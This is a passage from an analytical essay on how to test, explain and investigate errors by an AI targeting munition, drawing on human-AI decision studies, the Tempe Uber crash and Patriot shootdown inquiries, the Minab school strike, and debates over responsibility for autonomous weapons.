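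Outsiders can also now see less of the results. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the testing office had removed all its public reports from its website. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026), two Democratic members of Congress ask for the reports to be restored. They also argue that the Pentagon is violating a law for the 2026 fiscal year that requires it to request enough money for the testing office to do its job.

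DOT&E promised in March 2026 to overhaul its test policy and manuals, and to reduce or even eliminate the separation between the contractor's tests, developmental tests and operational tests. Pooling the results would make many trials unnecessary. But if the people who retrain the munition can see the images used in the final test, a clean result is much weaker evidence. The changes could therefore weaken the case for accepting test results in place of an explanation, which depends on someone independent having run the right tests.

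### Using explanations to choose the tests

Suppose that, unknown to anyone, the munition attacks one in five civilian trucks that carry a raised flat panel, such as an advertising board, and no other civilian vehicles. If these trucks make up one in 500 vehicles, the overall rate of false engagements is 0.04 per cent. A trial with 3,000 randomly chosen vehicles would include about six of these trucks, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the munition would attack none of them.

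Now suppose attribution maps lead the engineers to suspect flat panels, so they borrow 30 trucks with advertising boards. If the suspicion is right, the chance of 30 trials without a failure is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, so they will almost certainly find the fault with a hundredth of the effort. If the maps are wrong, they will have wasted 30 trials.

Finding the cause also makes the test results more useful elsewhere. The overall rate is the rate for panel trucks multiplied by their share of the traffic, 0.20 × 1/500 = 0.0004. On a road where one vehicle in 20 carries a panel, the engineers can calculate a new rate of 1 per cent, 25 times as high. Someone who knew only the overall figure of 0.04 per cent could not adjust it and might not realise that it needed adjusting. An explanation can therefore help when the mix of known objects changes, which is one kind of distribution shift.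 It does not help in this way with an object that nobody has thought of, so the engineers still need the random trials.

### Proving less by allowing less

A force can also reduce the amount it has to prove. Butler and Finelli's formula for the chance of at least one failure in a series applies directly to a search area with m civilian vehicles:

chance of at least one mistaken attack = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

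If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one error is 0.4 per cent for the four lorries in the commander's desert valley and 63 per cent for 1,000 vehicles on a motorway. To make the motorway as safe as the valley, the force would need an error rate of about 1 in 250,000 and about 750,000 trials without an error to demonstrate it, so it would be much easier to keep the munition away from the motorway.

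The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. For the munition, the claim might be that by day, over open desert, with no more than 10 civilian vehicles in the search area, the chance of a mistaken attack is below 1 per cent. Three thousand independent trials in those conditions without a mistaken attack would support it, and the force could skip the snow trials. The medical argument works for a claim this narrow, and nobody has to explain the scores, as long as the enemy hasn't found a way to trigger mistakes.

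Limits help only if the munition stays within them. Simple software can check its position, the time and the light, and call off the search if any of these is out of bounds. Engineers can test this software or prove it correct by ordinary methods. A more complex monitor would compare each camera image with the training images and abort if it looked too unfamiliar, which could stop an attack in unexpected snow. But the monitor will also make mistakes, so it needs its own trials, and it might not flag a drilling rig in a desert as unfamiliar.

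Use in the field can also add to the record. The autonomous version is a poor source because it destroys itself and may leave no account of what it hit. The advisory version is much better, since every box an operator rejects is a false alarm recorded in the real landscape, while a real enemy is trying to cause mistakes. A force could use only the advisory version until those munitions had encountered several thousand civilian vehicles, then decide whether the autonomous version was fit for the same area. Operators will mislabel some objects. The enemy will also keep adapting, so the force would have to keep flying some advisory munitions to find out when the record had gone out of date.

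## Whether explanations help operators catch errors

The advisory version of the munition is safer than the autonomous one only if its operator rejects the boxes the network mistakenly draws around cranes and lorries. Supporters of explainability hope that an operator who can see why the network scored an object at 0.88 will notice when the reason is bad. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly with civilians doing everyday tasks, and the results are fairly discouraging.

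### Two acceptance rates

An explanation can lead operators to accept more correct advice, to reject more wrong advice, or both, and a single accuracy figure can't show which. Suppose the network draws boxes around 100 objects it identifies as radars, and 90 of the boxes are correct. Without explanations, operators accept 80 per cent of the correct boxes and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. With an explanation beside each box, they accept 95 per cent of the correct boxes and 70 per cent of the wrong ones.

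| Result for 100 boxes | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Radars attacked | 72 | 85.5 |
| Radars mistakenly rejected | 18 | 4.5 |
| Wrong objects attacked | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong objects rejected | 6 | 3 |
| Right decisions in total | 78 | 88.5 |

Explanations raised the number of right decisions from 78 to 88.5, but they also raised the number of wrong objects attacked from 4 to 7. They made operators more willing to accept any box, which looks like an improvement only because most of the boxes were correct. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise the increase in right decisions.

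The same explanations can reduce the number of right decisions when the network is wrong more often. In the earlier search area with 10 radars and 1,000 civilian vehicles, about half the boxes were wrong. With 50 correct boxes and 50 wrong ones, the explanations would lower the number of right decisions from 70 to 62.5 and raise the number of wrong objects attacked from 20 to 35. At these acceptance rates, explanations increase the number of right decisions only if more than two thirds of the boxes are correct.

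Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. The first is the sign of overtrust, which psychologists often call overreliance or automation bias. They call the second algorithm aversion. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of explanations for alerts about intrusions into drones, logs each operator's decision before and after the advice appears. This shows whether people who changed their minds gave up a wrong answer or a right one.

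By the usual statistical standards, such a test would also need about 42 wrong boxes per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 70 per cent. If only one box in ten is wrong, that means about 420 boxes per display.

### Explanations that persuade

Early studies seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood it.

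Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Except for a group that worked alone, everyone saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words that LIME identified as influential, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a person.

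On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and also showing them an explanation made no real difference (88 per cent). On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the example of the 100 boxes. On the book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes for themselves.

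Explanations prepared by a person instead of by LIME did not significantly improve accuracy either. On the beer reviews, however, 70 per cent of people who saw these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. A force that asks operators whether a new display is useful will therefore learn little about how many errors they catch with it.

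Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested displays meant to make people think before they follow an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

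When the AI was wrong, participants who saw everything at once followed it 64 per cent of the time and picked the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. With the three displays that pushed people to think, they followed it 48 per cent of the time and were right 27 per cent of the time. Participants with no AI were right 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so the extra thinking recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three displays did about equally well. The more people liked and trusted a display, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

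The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is more useful for that, because it combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither adding an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

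Whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment with bird photographs, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, the figures were 73, 55 and 69 per cent respectively. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a sharper camera may help the munition's operator more than any explanation, because an operator who can recognise a crane unaided already has a reason to reject the box around it.

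Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather results from 420 papers on generative AI, and found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But this comparison has the same weakness Bansal and colleagues found in the early studies. Where the AI is better than people, a display that merely persuades them to accept its answers will also produce a larger gain. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and say it doesn't establish a cause. In the experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI still did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

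### Explanations that are quick to check

People may accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a coloured line showing the AI's route. When the suggestion was wrong, the line ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

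In small and medium-sized mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), people with the line accepted fewer wrong exits, apparently because following it was much less work than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

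These are the best results for explanations in any of the experiments, but they don't transfer well to attribution maps. A line through a wall proves that the suggested exit is wrong. If a map is bright over a crane's arm, the operator learns that the arm raised the score but still has to recognise it as an arm, and can do that just as well from the plain picture. The maze lines were also always accurate, whereas a map may not be faithful.

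A heat map might still help by directing the operator's attention to the right place. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of 20 papers on explanations, reports that heat maps helped people understand the AI's reasoning in complex visual tasks. They also increased trust and reliance, which is good only when the AI's advice is right. Other papers in the review found that explanations added to mental load or slowed people down.

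### Experiments on military decisions

In some experiments, people have followed even worthless advice about whom to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone targeting, which studied overtrust in general and didn't test explanations. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

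In the first simulation, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong. Their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. In the second simulation, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3 per cent of their answers when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

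Holbrook and colleagues say that the task doesn't resemble real military target identification. It tested memory, so participants could not do better by looking more closely at the picture, and they never found out whether they had been right. The results are therefore most relevant to an operator whose video is too poor to show what the object is.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to the munition's. It gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. The estimated chance that people would change their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those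 with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make operators more credulous than none, but the survey can't establish this because the people in it also differed in many other ways.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets switched to wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft during practice, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for this.

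Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of these rounds, and they conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than overtrust. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the correct advice and there was nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

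*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, is the only study that tested explanations on a targeting display with serving personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high, and explanations reduced this aversion.

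Less aversion means that personnel accepted more of the system's recommendations, as Bansal and colleagues would have predicted. This is an improvement if the additional recommendations they accepted were correct and the attacks lawful. But people may refuse to bomb a crowded building for reasons unrelated to whether the AI has identified the target correctly, and a display that makes them less likely to refuse does not obviously help. The experiment does count against the common fear that military personnel approve whatever the software recommends.

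Refusing a system's advice isn't always the cautious choice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the *Vincennes*'s combat system correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down. The munition's operator receives only a recommendation to attack, so refusing it means, at most, that a radar escapes attack. If the display also warned of likely civilian objects, people could die if the operator disbelieved a warning.

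A more accurate network may also make operators worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people overtrusted consistently accurate systems more than systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct boxes in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### Too little time to read anything

Explanations can't help operators who don't have time to read them. In the best-known example, early reports suggested that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to decide on each target it generated. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. They cite a later Washington Post article and say that the military's use of Lavender instead reflected its rules of engagement, meaning the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

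Explanations would have protected few people on either account. If operators had only a few seconds, they could not have weighed any reasons. If the commanders' choice of confidence level decided most cases, an explanation on an operator's screen would not have changed that choice. Similarly, when procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the failure to the organisation's leaders rather than to overtrust by an individual operator.

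Armed forces want these systems largely because they are fast. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI can turn processes that take hours or even days into seconds. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has shown that 20 people with the Maven Smart System, an American targeting aid, can do work that took 2,000 people in 2003. If the number of targets stays the same, each gets a hundredth of the staff time. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a fighter pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft on a list of targets sent rapidly by an accompanying drone.

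Suppose the laptop version of the network marks 480 possible radars in a day's satellite pictures, and two officers divide them up and spend eight hours each checking. They have two minutes for each mark. If the force buys more satellite pictures and the software marks 4,800, they have 12 seconds for each. Participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues took about 17 seconds to judge one review.

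### Better displays and their cost in time

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, divides the remedies for overtrust into two groups. The first gets people to weigh the evidence themselves, and the second helps them understand the system and how certain it is. The experiments support the first group more strongly.

The munition's display could show the plain picture first and reveal the box and the score only after the operator has judged whether the picture contains a radar. This might take 5 of the operator's 24 seconds. The operator would still know that the software had picked the object, unless the software also sent some pictures of vehicles with low scores. If half the pictures were low-scoring ones, the operator's work would double.

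Operators who decide first may still defer to the network. In both drone simulations, participants gave their own answer first, but most changed it when the robot disagreed. A force could therefore make an operator's first answer of "not a radar" final, so that the munition attacks only when the operator and the network have separately recognised a radar. The munition would then not attack radars that only the network recognised, and this loss may be too great if the video is poor.

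A compulsory wait of 30 seconds, as in the experiment with meals, is longer than the munition's approach, so the munition would have to circle. A circle with a radius of 500 metres takes it about 75 seconds, which gives the radar crew more time to react. But circling also lets the operator see the target from the other side, and a crane that looks like a radar from the front may not look like one from behind. For an officer with 100 satellite pictures to check, waiting 30 seconds on each would add 50 minutes.

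The maze studies suggest showing operators things they can check at a glance. The screen could show the object beside stored pictures of a radar, a crane and a weather radar from the same angle, instead of a heat map. The pictures would not explain the network, but an operator might need only a few seconds to compare them with the object. The screen could also show the network's second choice and the part of the picture that supports it. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, as they should, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Showing a second choice only when the network is unsure would not help when it gives a crane a very high score as a radar.

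Training operators takes time before the battle instead of during it. They could practise on recorded flights that contain far more wrong boxes than the network normally produces, and learn after each one whether they were right. The cadets' results are encouraging, although they don't show that West Point's training was the cause.

The most reliable way to give operators time is to limit how many boxes each receives. An officer who receives 30 boxes an hour on satellite images has two minutes for each. Any further boxes have to wait for another officer, and some of the radars they mark will have moved by then.

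## How investigators explain a mistaken attack

Operators will approve some wrong boxes however much time they have, and the autonomous version will make mistakes that no operator could have stopped. Investigators then have to explain these mistakes. They have weeks to do so, whereas an operator has seconds to decide. They also know which picture to study, while the reviewing lawyer had to consider every picture the munition might process.

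### From the records to the cause

Suppose the autonomous munition destroys a drilling rig in the desert and kills two crew members. According to the commander's page, the munition responds to flat panels raised above a truck but rarely to masts alone. The crew had fixed a small solar panel beside the mast.

The investigators first secure the network's weights, because the next battlefield update will overwrite them. They also need records of the threshold, the search area, the reconnaissance picture and the commander's page as it stood that morning.

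Next, investigators reconstruct what the camera delivered and what the network computed for each frame. A person standing beside the rig would have recognised it at once, but the camera may have delivered only a dark shape against the sun. The camera's and radio's clocks also have to agree. If one is two seconds ahead of the other, the investigators may study the wrong frames.

Then they replay the attack by running the stored frames through the stored weights. If the score matches the 0.91 in the flight log, they probably have the right inputs and software. A different score, such as 0.60, means something is missing or altered, and they have to find out what before going further. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, but that matters only for a score very close to the threshold of 0.85.

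Once the replay works, they can change one thing at a time:

| Change | Radar score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Mast removed from the picture | 0.89 |
| Solar panel removed | 0.24 |
| Levelled ground replaced with untouched sand | 0.81 |
| Original picture, last month's weights | 0.47 |

Three of these changes would have prevented the attack, so it had at least three causes: the panel, the levelled ground and the latest update. The investigators should confirm the first two by photographing a similar rig in the desert, because the network may have reacted to clumsy editing of the images rather than to the changes themselves. They can't say what each of the 25 million weights contributed, but they can explain the attack without knowing that. The network's opacity is a serious obstacle only if no change they can think of lowers the score, and then they may have to report the cause as unknown.

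The last row of the table involves human decisions. Someone chose the new training pictures, and someone decided whether to repeat the trials that the lawyer had required after each update. The investigators also need to know whether the panel was visible in the reconnaissance picture. If it was, the commander had a written warning about it.

### When the munition destroys itself

The explosion destroys the munition's computer, so investigators depend on what the force stored before launch and what the munition sent back by radio. The force can store the weights, settings and trial results at the base at almost no cost. The last frames are harder to save because the munition has to transmit them. Ten image patches of 120,000 numbers each, at one byte per number, total 1.2 megabytes. Sending them over a link of one megabit a second would take about 10 seconds, or about one second if they were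 compressed to a tenth of their size. The munition could send them just before it dives, preferably with one wider picture of the surroundings.

Jamming would block the transmission. It would not affect a crash-proof memory chip, but someone has to find the chip, possibly on ground the enemy holds. Encryption would stop both the enemy and independent investigators from reading it. Independent investigators learned so much from the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia because its computer was not encrypted. A force could encrypt the chip and promise to give an inquiry the key.

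If no frame survives, investigators can run other pictures of the rig through the network, such as a survivor's photographs. That would show whether the network tends to mistake such rigs for radars, but not what it computed that morning. The advisory version avoids most of this problem because it sends its pictures to the operator's screen, so the force only has to save them and the time of each decision.

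### Reading the logs of a fatal crash

The best public example of such an inquiry concerns a car. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A human operator sat behind the wheel. From Uber's data, the investigators worked out what the software had taken the woman for:

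| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
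| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating the woman as if she had just appeared, although she had been walking steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the software recognised an emergency, the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking its designers allowed, but only about 22 metres were left. The software then waited one second before braking, because Uber was worried about false alarms and had added a delay. It then began to slow the car only gently, because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften a collision.

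The timeline doesn't show why the software classified the woman as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. The investigators could explain the crash without knowing this, because so much depended on the rules engineers had written for what the software did with its labels. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The munition has fewer such rules between the network's output and the harm, so investigators would more often have to experiment on the network itself.

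The Tempe records also contradicted a witness. The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction, a camera showed her looking down 23 times in nearly three minutes, and her streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. But recordings can also mislead. The video made the road look much darker than it was, and in a test at the site, a police officer 637 feet away could see a colleague who was standing in for the woman.

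Uber supplied most of the data, so the investigators checked what they could against records from Volvo's modules in the car, and the two sets of records matched on how the car had moved. The simulations are weaker evidence. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and found that its factory emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, would have prevented the collision in 17. Uber reported that its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. Both companies had an interest in the results, which is a good reason for someone other than the manufacturer to run the replay after a mistaken attack.

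### The Patriot shootdowns

Explaining a mistaken attack may take a long investigation even when people can read the weapon's rules. On 22 March 2003 (23 March local time), an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars much as the munition does.

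Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to reply to an electronic signal that prompts aircraft to identify themselves. The British board could read these criteria and say what was wrong with them. They were very broad because the designers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. It's hard to imagine a board making such a direct finding about a neural network.

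But the criteria were only one of eight contributory factors. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the airspace, and they lacked one of the identification codes that allied aircraft were using. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have shown the fault.

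The investigating board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also examined a second shootdown, in which a Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. It found that investigators of the Patriot incidents often had too little data to establish the exact causes. Being able to read a system's rules doesn't help investigators much if they don't know what its sensors received.

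The Defense Science Board also explained that even a very rare error was likely during the campaign, because Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in airspace through which allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. This explanation would apply to a neural network too. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven.

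### Findings and allegations after Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, reports that the attack killed at least 157 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify its most important targets in this campaign. Many people have therefore asked whether AI chose the school.

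No official finding answers that. The New York Times (2026), citing officials, reported on 11 March that a continuing military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the Minab strike, possibly because of outdated targeting data. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, according to KEYT. By 23 October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and AI's role remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A UN mission has published its conclusions, reporting 157 deaths and grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

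Everything more specific about AI comes from unnamed sources. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the unpublished review. By this account, American databases had listed the site as military for years. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Staff used Maven to prepare target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. Maven's maker, Palantir, denied responsibility for the underlying data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Erfan's headline goes further than the article, which describes AI as one of several causes.

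The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* gives a different account. It relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them to save time. The people who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed humans. These accounts may concern different software, or one may be wrong. Investigators could settle the matter with logs showing whether a warning appeared, on whose screen, and who dismissed it.

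If the reports about the database are right, the opacity of neural networks had little to do with the deaths. Investigators can explain why a targeting system treated a school as a military site by tracing the school's database entry and finding out who last checked it. An attribution map would not help them. Such inquiries may become harder. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut civilian protection staff and scrapped a records database.

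### Who is responsible

To establish who could have foreseen an error, investigators need to know what people had been told beforehand, as well as what caused it. In Tempe, Uber's operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for it on a closed course, yet its software made no allowance for such people. Anyone who had compared the training course with the software's design could have seen the danger. The Defense Science Board called the failures of the Patriot identification system "not exactly a surprise", because they had occurred in many exercises. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

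Foresight also doesn't settle who is answerable, because that depends on who had a duty to act. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one, but it does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. This probably makes engineers more willing to talk. A force could separate its technical inquiries from its disciplinary ones in the same way, as long as it actually holds the disciplinary ones. The British board found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, so the people who may be answerable are those who wrote the rules and the criteria.

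Some philosophers think there may be nobody to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks by mistake. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a force can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong target, and they can't control what a learning machine will do. The commander didn't choose the target. Sparrow thought the machine couldn't be held responsible either, because nobody can punish it. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

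He had in mind machines that make choices in a much richer sense than the munition does. Later versions of the argument rely instead on people's ignorance, and fit the munition better. People usually deserve blame for a result only if they knew it might happen or should have known. If nobody can tell what the network responds to, perhaps nobody could have been expected to know about the solar panel. Criminal law has a similar gap, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who sincerely expected to hit a radar had neither.

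The usual reply is that people are responsible for the decision to field and use the weapon. The commander chose to launch a weapon that might attack a rig, even without choosing that rig as the target, and officials chose to issue the weapon. Ignorance excuses them only if they could not have found out more and had good reason to go ahead without knowing. Lawfare similarly blames the Defense Department's conduct for Minab, not the presence of AI in the targeting process.

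This reply works well for most versions of the drilling rig case. If the engineers skipped the trials after the update, they and their superiors are answerable, even though nobody understood the network. If the panel was clearly visible in the reconnaissance picture, the commander is answerable. If the engineers ran every trial, the picture showed no panel, and the network reacted to a combination that no reasonable person would have tested, then Sparrow is right that nobody deserves blame. But nobody may deserve blame for a guided bomb with a jammed fin either, and that doesn't make such bombs impermissible. The state can still compensate the families, and under Additional Protocol I it must answer for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty.

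Opacity makes blameless accidents more common and lets careless people pass off their mistakes as blameless. Engineers who skipped the network's trials can make the same claim as those who ran them, that nobody could have predicted what the network would do. Investigators could tell the two cases apart using the trial log and saved copies of the network's earlier weights. If a force has failed to keep these records, an inquiry should not presume that it was blameless.

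## Whether weapons should be more explainable than soldiers

Investigators can rerun the munition's attack on the drilling rig with the solar panel removed. They could do nothing like that with a soldier. Suppose the force had instead posted a sergeant on a ridge with a guided missile, and he had fired at the same rig because he took it for a radar. Investigators could ask him why, but they could not examine how his brain got from the sight of a truck to the word "radar", and his answer might be wrong even if he was honest. Armed forces rely on sergeants all the same. If that is acceptable, a ban on unexplainable weapons looks like a double standard:

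1. Nobody can tell from a soldier's brain why he identified an object as a target.
2. The reasons soldiers give afterwards are often unreliable.
3. Armed forces still send soldiers to fight once they have trained and tested them.
4. No difference between soldiers and opaque weapons justifies asking more of the weapons.
5. So it is inconsistent to forbid a weapon merely because nobody can explain its choices.

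The psychological evidence bears on the second step, while most of the replies attack the fourth.

### Who makes the argument

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues against requiring civilian software, such as programs that help officials decide on bail, to be more explainable than people. It objects to proposals like one from a House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. A judge could not meet that standard either, because he can list the factors behind a sentence but cannot explain how his brain weighed them.

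Zerilli and colleagues still want software to give explanations, of the everyday kind that people give each other. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations in terms of physics, of design, and of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house, not which neurons fired. Zerilli and colleagues would accept an explanation that tells a driver she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night.

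The investigators' finding that the munition would have spared the rig without its solar panel has the same form. This version of the argument therefore counts against demanding an account of all 25 million weights, but not against demanding a reason that a commander could use. The argument also wasn't written for weapons. Zerilli and colleagues assume that software has less built-in bias than people, but they exclude tools designed to harm groups of people, such as lethal autonomous weapons, from that assumption.

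Wood comes closest to a military version. He replies to the tunnel example that commanders can't know in advance what soldiers will do there either. He adds that people can predict what a fully determinate program will do in a given situation better than they can predict what soldiers will do. By that measure, the munition is more predictable than the sergeant, because it gives the same picture the same score every time. But Wood uses the comparison to argue that forces should rely on long familiarity with a system, which is a more modest conclusion than the fifth step.

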